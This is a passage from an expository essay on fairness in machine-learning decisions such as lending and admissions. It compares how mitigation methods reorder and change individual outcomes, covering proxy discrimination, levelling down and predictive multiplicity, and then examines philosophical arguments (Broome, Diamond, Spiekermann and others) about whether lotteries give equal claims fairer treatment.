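- Adversarial training: train the classifier against a second model that tries to guess people's groups from its output.
- Exponentiated gradient: train a series of classifiers with changing penalties, and combine them into a random ensemble.
- Reject option: reverse the decisions about which the original model was least certain.
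- Group thresholds: apply Hardt and colleagues' separate thresholds to the original scores.

For each method, let $\Delta$ be the set of people whose decision differs from the original model's. The overlap between $k$ methods is

$$\frac{|\Delta_1 \cap \Delta_2 \cap \dots \cap \Delta_k|}{|\Delta_1 \cup \Delta_2 \cup \dots \cup \Delta_k|},$$

the number of people whose decision every method changed, divided by the number whose decision at least one method changed. Suppose one method closes the lender's gap by accepting three more women, and another does so by accepting one of those three and refusing two men. Between them they change five decisions and have one in common, so the overlap is 20%.

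The overlap was below 9% on every dataset. For equal acceptance rates on the Credit data it was below 2%.

The low overlap on the Credit data is weaker evidence than it seems that the methods picked different people. The reject option changed only 0.42% of decisions and the exponentiated gradient changed 18.41%, so even if the smaller set had lain entirely inside the larger one, the overlap would have been only about 2.3% (0.42/18.41). On the Adult data, the same calculation allows an overlap of up to 45%, so the observed overlap of less than 9% shows that the methods picked different people.

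The models also differed somewhat in accuracy. On the Adult data, the exponentiated gradient model was 77% accurate, while the fair representations, adversarial and reject option models were between 81.7% and 83.2% accurate. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the exponentiated gradient model's higher error rate.

### The same method, trained again

Krco and colleagues also trained each method ten times on the same data. The table shows the share of decisions that changed in an average run and the share that changed in all ten.

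| Method | Adult, average | Adult, every run | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair representations | 11.66% | 2.40% | 24.51% | 3.25% |
| Adversarial training | 11.55% | 4.15% | 16.54% | 1.51% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.89% | 0.06% | 31.12% | 29.70% |
| Reject option | 11.17% | 11.17% | 13.64% | 13.64% |
| Group thresholds | 8.57% | 8.49% | 15.98% | 13.52% |

On the Adult data, the exponentiated gradient method changed nearly a fifth of all decisions in each run, but almost nobody's decision changed in all ten runs. This is probably partly because the method outputs a random ensemble. Requiring a change in every run is also a strict standard, since a person whose decision changes with probability 0.9 in each run has only a 35% chance of seeing it change in all ten. The same method was very stable on COMPAS. Overall, though, the two methods that only adjust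 an existing model's decisions were far more consistent than those that train a new one.

The study's practical proposal is an audit called FRAME, which compares the original model with its replacement by asking five questions:

- How many people did the change affect?
- How many of them gained, and how many lost?
- What happened to the acceptance rates?
- Which kinds of people did it affect?
- Is the new model still unfair to some subgroups?

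An auditor can find who gains and who loses using only the two models' decisions on test data, along with people's features and groups. On the Adult data, more than 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient and 15% of those made by fair representations did nothing to close the gap, because they accepted a man or refused a woman. The women affected by fair representations differed in marital status and education from those affected by adversarial training. However, retraining the same methods produced different patterns. Among people under about 26, one sex's acceptance rate was generally still less than half the other's, even though the overall rates were nearly equal.

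### Rewarding traits that go with sex

Women can lose from a measure meant to help them, partly because many methods use the sensitive trait during training but not in the finished model. This is meant to achieve both equal impact and equal treatment, but *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed how it can go wrong.

The example is a simulated employer that has always hired on work experience alone. A candidate with 12 years of experience had a 99% chance of being hired, and one with 8 years had less than 1%. Women average 5 years of experience and men 11, so the employer hired far more men. The data also include hair length, which the employer never considered but which is greater on average among women.

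Lipton and colleagues then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without using anyone's sex as an input. They used a method that Zafar and Gummadi, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on intra-group fairness, had developed with others. The model made the hiring rates nearly equal by rewarding long hair. As a result, several women with more than 12 years of experience lost job offers because their hair was short, while several long-haired men with too little experience gained offers.

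The model could raise the women's rate only by favouring people who were probably women, and hair length was its only clue to sex. If the other columns had revealed everyone's sex exactly, a flexible enough model could have applied a lower threshold to all women, which would have been equal treatment in form only. An employer also gains from adding columns that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, because they make the gap easier to close.

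Separate thresholds for men and women avoid the problem. Baumann and colleagues found them the most profitable way to equalise acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues prove that they are also the most accurate. A model that doesn't use sex as an input can at best match them. Separate thresholds are still optimal if the employer also requires that no woman accepted by the original model is rejected.

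A realistic test used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other columns in the data predicted sex only slightly better than chance. When the researchers used the same method as before to correct the bias against women, 43 applicants in the half of the data used for testing lost their places, including five women whose applications resembled men's. Five is a small number, and the bias was artificial.

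*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model for graduate admissions that reaches parity between men and women by favouring subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning then does worse because of her subject.

### When separate thresholds are enough

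Separate thresholds keep the original order within each group, so they are a good remedy only if that order was right. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) formalize this as a theorem in *Reranking Individuals*. They distinguish a person's fair probability of a good result, $p$, from the score $S$ that a model learns from biased data.

In their example, a model uses people's sex and years of education to predict whether they have a high income. Men and women are equally educated and equally capable, so the fair probability for someone with $x$ years of education is $x/50$ for either sex. But employers underpay women, and the model learns a score of $x/50$ for men and only 90% of that for women.

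Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.3. Men then need 15 years of education, and women need 16.7. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.27 reduces their requirement to 15 years. Because men and women are equally educated, this also equalises their acceptance rates. The change closes the gap completely and leaves the ranking among women the same.

Now change the example so that the bias is worse for mothers, whose scores are 80% of what they should be.

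| Applicant | Years of education | Fair probability | Score, same bias for all women | Score, more bias against mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 15 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Woman without children | 16 | 0.32 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Mother | 17 | 0.34 | 0.306 | 0.272 |

In the last column, any threshold for women that admits the mother also admits the woman without children, who is less qualified. If the lender should accept only people with a fair probability of at least 0.33, no threshold on this score gives the right result for both women.

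The theorem covers the general case. Every optimal decision rule based on fair probabilities can be reproduced with one threshold per group on the biased score if and only if, within each group,

$$p(\text{person } i) < p(\text{person } j) \;\Rightarrow\; S(\text{person } i) < S(\text{person } j).$$

Here a rule is "optimal" if no other rule accepts more qualified people without also accepting more unqualified ones. If the score ranks two members of a group in the opposite order to their fair probabilities, as it did with the two women, some fair cut-off falls between them, and no threshold on the score can match it. If the score never reverses this order, it rises with the fair probability, so each fair cut-off corresponds to a threshold on the score.

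So a lender that believes its data are biased only between groups has no good reason to reorder people within them. But nobody observes fair probabilities, and biased data alone can't show whether the condition holds. The theorem also assumes that bias is the score's only flaw. Real scores contain ordinary errors too, so a new model may reorder people because it predicts better.

### How much reordering the methods cause

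Goethals and colleagues then measured how much seven methods reordered the rankings on five datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. The table converts tau into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Ranking accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a high income scores above a randomly chosen woman without one. All the figures are for the Adult data, in which 23.9% of people have a high income.

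| Method | Accepted overall | Gap between men and women (points) | Pairs of women still in the original order | Ranking accuracy among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 26.0 | 100% | 81% |
| Fair representations | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Disparate impact remover | 17.4% | 16.4 | 86% | 82% |
| Adversarial training | 16.1% | 9.0 | 89% | 83% |
| Meta fair classifier | 17.8% | 13.9 | 82% | 79% |
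| Reject option | 39.3% | 5.5 | 100% | 81% |
| Random reversals | 15.1% | 4.6 | 100% | 81% |
| Group thresholds | 16.7% | 0.5 | 100% | 81% |

The disparate impact remover adjusts the training data, and the meta fair classifier takes a fairness criterion as one of its inputs. "Random reversals", a method for equalised odds, flips a calculated number of decisions in each group. It doesn't change the scores, which is why its figure is 100%, but it chooses at random whose decisions to flip, so a woman with a high score can lose her place while a lower-scoring woman gains one.

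Fair representations gave the most extreme result. It closed the gap almost completely by refusing nearly everyone, and it ranked the women no better than chance. Its overall accuracy was still 77%, about what a model would get by refusing every applicant. On the Dutch census data, it accepted everybody.

The study used default settings without tuning, so its results don't show the methods at their best. On law school data, the meta fair classifier ranked almost everyone backwards, which looks more like a failed run than an effect of enforcing fairness. Still, the acceptance rates of 0.5% and 39.3% show how little a small gap reveals about a model. A lender with money for a fixed number of loans could not use either model without adjusting it. Goethals and colleagues recommend comparing methods by how well they rank the members of each group, then choosing thresholds to suit the number of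 places available.

Adversarial training changed the order of about one in nine pairs of women, and the new ranking matched their recorded incomes slightly better. Reordering therefore does not always make a ranking worse, at least if recorded incomes are a fair standard.

### Levelling down

Closing a gap can also leave nobody better off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to methods that make a better-off group worse off without helping the other group, which they call levelling down. If a lender can make only 23 loans, lending to more women means lending to fewer men, but this isn't levelling down because some women gain.

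Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it catches 60% of future cases among Black patients and 80% among white patients. The designers lower the risk threshold for calling Black patients in for checks until the system catches 70% of their cases. Lowering it further would produce too many false alarms. The designers can still equalise the rates by reducing the rate for white patients to 70%. The system then misses another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits.

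Ordinary methods tend to close a gap partly by making the better-off group worse off, because they equalise rates with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Reversing a decision loses the least accuracy when the prediction behind it is uncertain, and both groups have some uncertain predictions. Reversing uncertain decisions against the better-off group therefore loses less accuracy than reversing confident ones in favour of the worse-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, and both times the gap closed partly because the better-off group did worse. They also describe an earlier study of image recognition, by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods reduced the share of true cases found in every group.

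The experiments by Krco and colleagues include a pure case. These are the shares of people who received the beneficial prediction, which was a high income in the Adult data and a prestigious occupation in the Dutch data.

| | Original model | Reject option | Fair representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 27.9% | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| Adult, women | 8.8% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Dutch, men | 65.3% | 30.7% | 42.9% |
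| Dutch, women | 29.8% | 29.8% | 43.5% |

The reject option lowered the men's rate of beneficial outcomes almost to the women's and left the women's unchanged. Fair representations doubled the women's rate on the Adult data. Reporting only the gap would make the two methods look equally good. The same method can also have different effects in different tests. In those by Goethals and colleagues, the reject option accepted the most people and fair representations refused nearly everyone.

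More recent work finds similar effects. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a model of loan defaults that predicted default 2.8 times as often for low-income borrowers as for high-income ones. A fairness constraint lowered this ratio to 0.97, and the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced differences in who saw ads for opportunities, as the settlement required, but it also made the ads more expensive to run, so fewer people saw them.

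Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rates, such as requiring the system to catch at least 70% of cancers in every group. Baumann suggests keeping equality as the aim but adding a baseline for each group, so that equality can't be reached by harming the better-off group.

Both proposals would stop the worst cases, but a minimum rate applies to the group as a whole, so it doesn't protect any particular member. In the admissions experiment, women's admission rate rose relative to men's, but five women still lost their places. Protecting them requires a rule about individuals, such as the condition that Lipton and colleagues add to their thresholds.

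### Fairness constraints and arbitrary predictions

Predictive multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate but make conflicting predictions about the same person. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fairness constraint can increase this conflict, even though it rules some models out.

Researchers trained ten models to predict the performance of US high school students, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. The models' predictions mostly agreed. The researchers then applied a method that brings the groups' error rates closer together. The new models were again similar in accuracy and fairness, but they agreed about roughly half of the students. For 20% of students, the prediction depended on the seed and was close to a coin flip.

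Suppose a single threshold gives a lender the fewest errors but leaves an average gap in error rates of 0.15, when the rules allow only 0.10. That threshold is forbidden, and two others, one higher and one lower, may be tied for second best. Anyone who scores between them is accepted or refused depending on which one the lender happens to choose.

In principle, models that are equally accurate for every group can conflict over every person. If ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of every group, with no overlap, they all have the same accuracy, but one model contradicts the other nine about each person.

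The effect varied by method. On Brazilian exam data, two methods made predictions more consistent for half of the students and much less consistent for the other half, while a third produced models that agreed on about 90% of students. Averaging scores over sets of 30 models brought the variation back down to its level before the fairness method was applied, while the gap stayed small. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey, also reports that fairness constraints can increase multiplicity and that averaging can often reduce it.

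*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) gives a reason not to generalise from the worst results. The study used records of about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia to build 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similarly small differences in error rates between groups. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but any two of them agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. The models also had to satisfy extra conditions, for instance that progress in rehabilitation never raises a person's risk score, and this may have limited the disagreement.

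This result is consistent with the tiny overlaps that Krco and colleagues found, because the two measures have different denominators. If two methods each changed a different tenth of all decisions, their overlap would be zero, but they would still agree about 80% of people. Most people may get the same answer from every reasonable model, while the outcomes of those whom mitigation could help or harm depend on the method chosen. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), earlier research found that conflicting predictions disproportionately affect members of minority groups.

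For the remaining 30% of prisoners, Singh and Castillo propose using each person's lowest predicted risk across the 78 models. Compared with the simple scoring models trained without the fairness search, this cut the share of non-reoffenders labelled as risks from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend it with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. A lender with a fixed budget couldn't do the same, because giving every applicant the benefit of the doubt would mean making more loans than it can afford.

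Even a finished model can select different people on different machines. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the records and the threshold fixed and changed only the precision of the arithmetic. For one small language model, a common faster setting reversed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. The two sets of reversed decisions overlapped by 38%, using the same measure as Krco and colleagues. No fairness audit result changed under the main tests.

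This problem is minor in practice because it affects only about one decision in 5,000. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run mattered more. A larger model compressed to 8-bit numbers selected 54% of people in an employment task, up from 45% before compression, and passed an audit by sex that the uncompressed version had failed. When the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed version failed on demographic parity.

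Nearly all of this evidence concerns models' outputs, but in many settings a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models affects that decision. An admissions officer who overrules the score in borderline cases might remove much of the arbitrariness or add to it.

### When reordering is the purpose

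A defender of these methods can reply that mitigation is supposed to change who gets the beneficial outcome, and that a ranking learned from biased data isn't worth preserving. This is a good reply when the bias operates within a group, as in the example with the mother. Goethals and colleagues accept it, and add that such a correction may be right even if it appears to make the ranking less accurate, because the labels used to measure accuracy have the same bias. They also accept that separate thresholds aren't always possible. The law may forbid them, or the lender may not know applicants' sex. Closing the gap may then require some reordering.

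But the reply doesn't apply to most of the reordering in these experiments. The methods used one sensitive trait and had one target, a smaller gap between two groups. They had no information that mothers, or any other women, had been ranked too low, so they could correct such a bias only by luck. A real correction for bias against mothers should also help mothers every time the model is trained, but Krco and colleagues found that the kinds of women affected changed from one training run to the next.

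We can therefore ask a lender that wants to reorder applicants to name the bias it is correcting, and to show over repeated training runs that the gains go to the people harmed by that bias. Some arbitrary choices will remain, because a lender with one loan left and two equally good applicants must reject one. Whether a random seed is a fair way to choose between them depends on what we owe people with equal claims.

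## The argument that equal claims deserve equal chances

A lender with one loan left and two equally good applicants could toss a coin. If it lets its model decide instead, the result will depend on some small difference between the applicants or some accident of training. Many people think the coin is fairer. For the members of one sensitive group, the argument goes like this:

1. Some members of the group have equal claims to the beneficial outcome.
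2. There is too little of the benefit for all of them, and nobody can divide it.
3. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally.
4. When only some people can have the benefit, an equal chance for each is the nearest available thing to equal treatment.
5. A deterministic classifier gives some of these people a chance of 1 and the others a chance of 0.
6. So it is less fair to them than a lottery with the same group rates.

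If the four women of 2017 have equal claims, this argument favours the ensemble over $C_1$. It doesn't show that the lender should use the ensemble, because a lender has to consider more than fairness.

### Two people and one good

The case for the coin looks obvious, but it conflicts with a well-known theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, the theorem has three premises about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

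- What is better for each individual follows expected utility theory, in which the value of a prospect is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- What is better overall follows the same theory.
- If one prospect is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

Harsanyi proved that the overall value of a prospect must then be a sum of its values for individuals.

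In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theory with an example of two people and one indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving the good to person 1 produces a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected value of 1/2, so the expected total is also 1, and Harsanyi's theory ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives person 2 a "fair shake".

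*Fairness and risk attitudes* describes the two options by what happens in each state of the world, which here means each way the coin can land.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The toss decides | Person 1 gets the good | Person 2 gets the good |
| Person 1 gets it regardless | Person 1 gets the good | Person 1 gets the good |

If it doesn't matter which person has the good, the options are equally good whether the coin lands heads or tails. Expected utility theory then implies that they are equally good overall, so Diamond had to reject the premise that overall goodness follows that theory. This is a weakness in his position, because it is odd to call an option better when it is no better however the coin lands.

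One way to avoid this problem is to describe the outcomes more fully. Person 1 getting the good after a fair toss is then a different outcome from person 1 getting it when person 2 never had a chance, and the second is worse because it is unfair. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that this is partly right but notes that it doesn't settle exactly how to redescribe the outcomes.

Other philosophers side with Diamond. According to Broome, David McCarthy gives up the same premise and defends ex-ante prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people with poor prospects. This view resembles raising each woman's chance to a power below 1, which ranks the ensemble above $C_1$. But the view treats poor prospects as bad without explaining what is unfair about them.

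### What counts as a claim

Broome offered an explanation in two papers, "Selecting People Randomly" (1984) and "Fairness" (1990). In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller sets out the theory and argues that most commentators have misread it.

Some reasons for giving someone a good are owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. A claim can come from a need, a right or a debt of gratitude, among other things, but not every need creates one. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim to one from a neighbour they have helped, but not from most other people.

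On this theory, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts. Because this requirement is purely comparative, giving nobody anything meets it perfectly. Broome treats the requirement to satisfy claims at all as separate from fairness. A doctor who can treat only one of two patients should treat one, even though treating neither would be fairer.

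A lottery is always second best in fairness because it gives people equal chances but unequal outcomes. Piller thinks the benefit sometimes isn't worth this loss of fairness. For example, two children who can't agree on a family outing may both prefer staying at home to a draw that the other might win.

This account of claims makes the argument's first premise harder to establish than it looks. Of the five women who applied for two loans, Anna was the most likely to repay. That gives the lender a financial reason to choose her, but the lender doesn't obviously owe her a loan. Perhaps none of the five has a claim to a loan, in which case Broome's theory doesn't apply. A claim to consideration is more plausible, because a lender that invites applications on stated terms arguably owes the same consideration to everyone who meets them. Claims on public bodies, such as a sick person's claim to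 treatment or a child's claim to a school place, are often stronger.

The premise about scarcity also fails in some of the field's standard examples. A court that releases one low-risk defendant on bail can usually release another. If the two have equal claims to release, both should be released, and a lottery between them would be needlessly unfair to the loser.

### Why a chance matters to someone who loses

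After the ensemble's draw, some women have loans and others don't, just as under $C_1$. It isn't obvious why the women without loans should care that they had a chance.

One answer is that a chance of receiving a good is itself a share of that good. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager argued in 1988 that if there are $G$ units of a good and $P$ people with equal entitlements, a lottery gives each person a $G/P$ chance of one unit, and so equally divides a good that can't be physically divided. The obvious objection is that people can't use a chance as they would use the good, and after the draw each winner has a whole unit and the chances no longer exist.

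Piller argues that Broome's case for lotteries doesn't depend on chances being worth anything. A lender can treat people equally or unequally both in how it distributes chances and in how it distributes loans. A lottery distributes chances equally but loans unequally, while simply choosing someone distributes both unequally. The lottery is therefore fairer, even if a losing ticket is worthless. But a sceptic who cares only about who gets a loan will want to know why the distribution of chances should count as treatment at all.

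Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, gives a fuller answer by listing three things that lotteries may do: keep out favouritism, express equal respect and distribute chances. Keeping out favouritism doesn't require equal chances, since even a biased coin will do it if nobody knows which way the bias goes when they assign heads and tails. A deterministic rule fixed before anyone applies can also stop the lender from favouring its friends, so this function gives the ensemble little advantage over $C_1$.

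Spiekermann's own proposal starts from the idea that a good lottery lets us truthfully tell the loser that they could easily have won. Equal probabilities are not enough for this. In one of his examples, two people aged 50 compete for a good, and the allocator gives it to whoever drew the lower number in a university admissions lottery decades earlier. That lottery was fair, and nobody remembers the numbers. But a different number would have sent the loser to another city, with other friends and another life, so the person who could easily have won would have been someone quite different.

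Much the same is true of women 3 and 4 under $C_1$. They could have had a loan if their incomes had been high, but for many people a high income would have required a different life. Under the ensemble, a different result of the coin toss would have been enough for them to get a loan.

A meritocrat can answer that "your income is too low" is a better reason than "you lost the toss", because it is about the applicant. That is right when income helps predict repayment. In the 2017 example, half of the women in each income group repay, so income doesn't help predict it. The lender would be giving women 3 and 4 a reason that has no bearing on whether they deserve a loan.

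### Whether a random seed is already a lottery

A deterministic model's predictions often depend on chance during training. For some of the US high school students, for example, the prediction depended on the random seed used in training. So perhaps these students had already had their chance when the model was trained, and a second lottery would add nothing.

Spiekermann distinguishes epistemic probability, which depends on the evidence someone has, from objective chance, which he defines as depending on the widest evidence that is or could be available. When a tossed coin has landed under a cup, someone who hasn't looked should still give heads a probability of one half, but the objective chance of heads is already 0 or 1, because anyone could lift the cup. Similarly, a loan applicant may not know what a trained model will decide, but the lender could find out by running her file, so her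 objective chance of getting the loan is already 0 or 1 when she applies.

In Spiekermann's view, it is worse for the loser if the draw was over before she began to hope, because she then learns that her hope was always in vain. A seed is still better than the old university number, because a different seed would have changed only the decision and left the applicant's life as it was. The lender can therefore say that she, as she is now, could have had the loan.

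Seeds have other defects as lotteries. They needn't give equal chances, since one woman might be accepted under 90 of 100 seeds and another, with an equal claim, under only 10. A developer can also try several seeds and keep the model it likes best, which removes the protection against favouritism. And the same draw decides every application until someone retrains the model.

In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders argues that lotteries are fair because they give each person an equal chance, as a substitute for that person's equal claim. He argues that this can be a reason to prefer a deliberately constructed lottery to a "natural" one. A lender that wants a fair draw should therefore construct one with known chances rather than rely on the arbitrary effects of model training.

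The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary algorithmic decision is not morally troubling in itself, except in special circumstances. On this view, a lender usually wrongs nobody if it rejects an applicant because of its model's random seed. Arbitrariness becomes a serious concern when the same algorithm, or several algorithms based on the same data, arbitrarily excludes a person from a broad range of opportunities.

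Broome's theory is stricter, because a person with an equal claim can complain of unfairness even if only one decision-maker ever refuses her. But the two views conflict only where applicants have claims. If nobody has a claim on a private lender, a single arbitrary refusal is not unfair under Broome's theory either. The conflict is sharpest when a public body distributes something it owes to people, such as housing or medical care, and Broome seems to have the better case there.

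### When one claim is stronger than another

Most applicants are not equally qualified. The table shows four ways to share two loans among the five women, and each woman's chance of a loan under each. For illustration, the strength of a woman's claim is taken to be her probability of repaying.

| | Anna | Beth | Clara | Dora | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of repaying | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
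| Choose the best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight chances by strength of claim | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Equal chances for everyone at 0.5 or above | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal chances for everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The argument calls for equal chances only when claims are equal, so it gives little support to the last option. Binns reports the complaint that choosing members of an underrepresented group at random to "make up the numbers" wrongs better qualified people who lose out to those drawn. Some of the people who lose out belong to the same group.

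Broome favours weighted chances. He says that weaker claims require some satisfaction and stronger ones must not simply override them. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. Suppose one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, and a life matters about a thousand times more than a finger. A weighted lottery would give the second person about a one in a thousand chance of getting it. Hooker can't see how it could be right to take even that risk with her life, and thinks it completely fair to satisfy the stronger claim.

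Piller points out that the example mixes fairness with the size of the benefit, since a person's life is worth far more to them than a finger. In his own example, the benefit is the same for both people. They have finished a task early, and one of them can go home. If one did much more of the work, it seems unfair to risk sending the other home. But if one did only slightly more, a weighted lottery seems a good idea. In a similar case from Broome, two equally needy people should each have a 50% chance of getting food, and it is implausible that one of them should lose all chance by becoming very slightly less needy.

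Piller argues that Broome's theory can be consistent with both judgements, because it includes unfairness in the result as well as in the chances. Suppose the unfairness of a result equals the strength of the claim that loses. With claims of 9 and 1, giving the good to the stronger claimant leaves an unfairness of 1, while a weighted lottery leaves an average of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$. With claims of 5.1 and 4.9, giving it to the stronger claimant leaves 4.9, and the lottery leaves an average of about 5.0. So the lottery nearly doubles the average unfairness of the result in the first case but barely raises it in the second, where the gain from spreading the chances can easily outweigh the increase.

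Weighted lotteries also need numbers for the strength of people's claims. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that Broome's theory rules out the methods that might supply these numbers, and conclude that fairness doesn't require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Sharadin (2016) defends weighted lotteries against their argument. Broome doesn't want "proportion" taken too precisely, which makes the problem less serious for a human committee but doesn't help a programmer much, because software needs an exact chance for every applicant.

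Sometimes unequal chances are better for everyone. Saunders, in *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, argues that a government can treat citizens impartially without giving them equal chances when their situations differ, and that it may consider need and effects on vaccine production. Suppose there are 100 doses for 1,000 people. An equal lottery gives each person a 10% chance. If the government first vaccinates ten factory workers, who can then make another 200 doses, the other 990 people share 290 doses and have a 29% chance each.

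### Differences too small to trust

Several philosophers, including George Sher, David Wasserman and Peter Stone, hold that only exactly equal claims justify a lottery. Scores with enough decimal places hardly ever tie. If claims are as finely graded as those scores, the argument would apply to almost no cases on their view.

People with different scores can still have equal claims. Suppose one woman scores 0.51 and another 0.49, and each score has a typical error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the lender knows nothing else, there is only about a 61% chance that the woman with the higher score is the better prospect. A rule that always picks the higher score gives the first woman a chance of 1 of being picked and the second a chance of 0, based on this slight evidence.

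A meritocrat can reply that 61% is still better than 50%, and that over thousands of loans the lender will pick better borrowers by using all the information it has. This is true and gives the lender a good reason to follow the score, but it is less convincing as a justification to the woman who loses, because the lender has little evidence that her claim is weaker.

A lottery within a band of scores only moves the problem to the edge of the band. With a cut-off at 0.5, a woman who scores 0.51 has the same chance as Anna, and a woman who scores 0.49 has none. Weighted chances avoid this sudden drop, since women with nearly equal scores always have nearly equal chances. Dwork and colleagues' condition on similar people has the same effect.

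The lender could also break the tie with another fact, such as who applied first, but it would then have to explain why that fact matters only between equals. If the fact bears on people's claims, the lender should have counted it from the start. Using a fact that doesn't bear on them gives the winner an advantage that nobody can justify to the loser, whereas a lottery doesn't need that kind of justification.

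### Group averages and individual chances

The argument for equal chances is about individuals, and researchers often describe individual and group fairness as conflicting. Binns thinks the conflict is superficial, and argues that the important question is why people differ.

In his example, a college admits students partly by their scores on the SAT, a standardised American test. If the college believes that unjust obstacles lower one group's scores, it can express that belief with a group measure, such as equal acceptance rates, or with an individual measure. If the obstacles lower the group's scores by 100 points on average, the college can treat a member who scores 1,500 as similar to an outsider who scores 1,600. If it believes that the difference comes from free choices, it can use the scores unadjusted or require only that predictions be equally well calibrated in both groups. Either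 type of measure can therefore express either belief, and the measures conflict only when they reflect different beliefs.

Binns also considers the ideal of judging each person entirely on their own case. Neither type of measure meets it, because even an individually fair model treats people alike when they have the same recorded features.

His argument works well for comparisons between groups, but it doesn't settle how chances should be distributed within a group. Adding 100 points to every woman's score changes the gap between each woman and each man, but not the gaps among women. Two colleges could agree completely about the obstacles women face and still disagree about whether two women with similar scores should have similar chances.

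Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, develop a principle that deliberately stops at the level of groups. It uses three quantities. The justifier $J$ is whatever makes unequal outcomes just, such as need or merit. $U$ is the benefit or harm a person receives. $G$ is a socially salient group, meaning one that shapes how people interact in many areas of life. A procedure satisfies fair equality of chances if

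$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid G=g,\, J=j] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid G=g',\, J=j] \quad \text{for all groups } g, g' \text{ and every } j.$$

The principle is that equally deserving people should have the same expected benefit whichever group they belong to. Suppose a city gives cash assistance to keep children in school, and justice means helping exactly those who would otherwise drop out. The justifier is then the true label, which is whether a child would drop out without help, and the benefit is the decision. In this case the principle requires equalised odds. Among children who would drop out, the chance of getting help must be the same for every race, and the same must hold among children who would stay.

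The principle allows a good deal of luck inside each group. Loi and colleagues say that a procedure may favour people born on even days over equally deserving people born on odd days, as long as no socially salient group gains from it. They consider this result unjust because equally deserving people end up with unequal benefits, but the procedure can still be fair. Lotteries are the clearest example, since they are fair on this principle whatever the groups are but typically produce many unjust outcomes.

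If the justifier is whether someone would repay, all three classifiers from 2017 satisfy the principle, because each has the same error rates for men and women. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer the ensemble. Satisfying it also doesn't show that $C_1$ is fair, because Loi and colleagues present the principle as a necessary condition of fairness and allow for other conditions.

They call Broome's view far stronger than equality of error rates, since it would require giving every equally deserving person the same individual chance. They think the view is very unlikely to connect the statistical measures in use with our intuitions about fairness, partly because most algorithmic decisions are deterministic. That is a good reason not to use Broome to justify existing group measures, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong, because those measures might leave out something that matters.

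A related framework questions whether equal claims call for equality at all. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, let the user choose a "claim differentiator", which identifies people with equal claims, and then separately choose a pattern of justice:

- Egalitarianism makes expected benefits equal.
- Maximin makes the worst-off as well off as possible.
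- Prioritarianism adds up everyone's benefits but gives extra weight to the worst-off.
- Sufficientarianism brings everyone up to a minimum.

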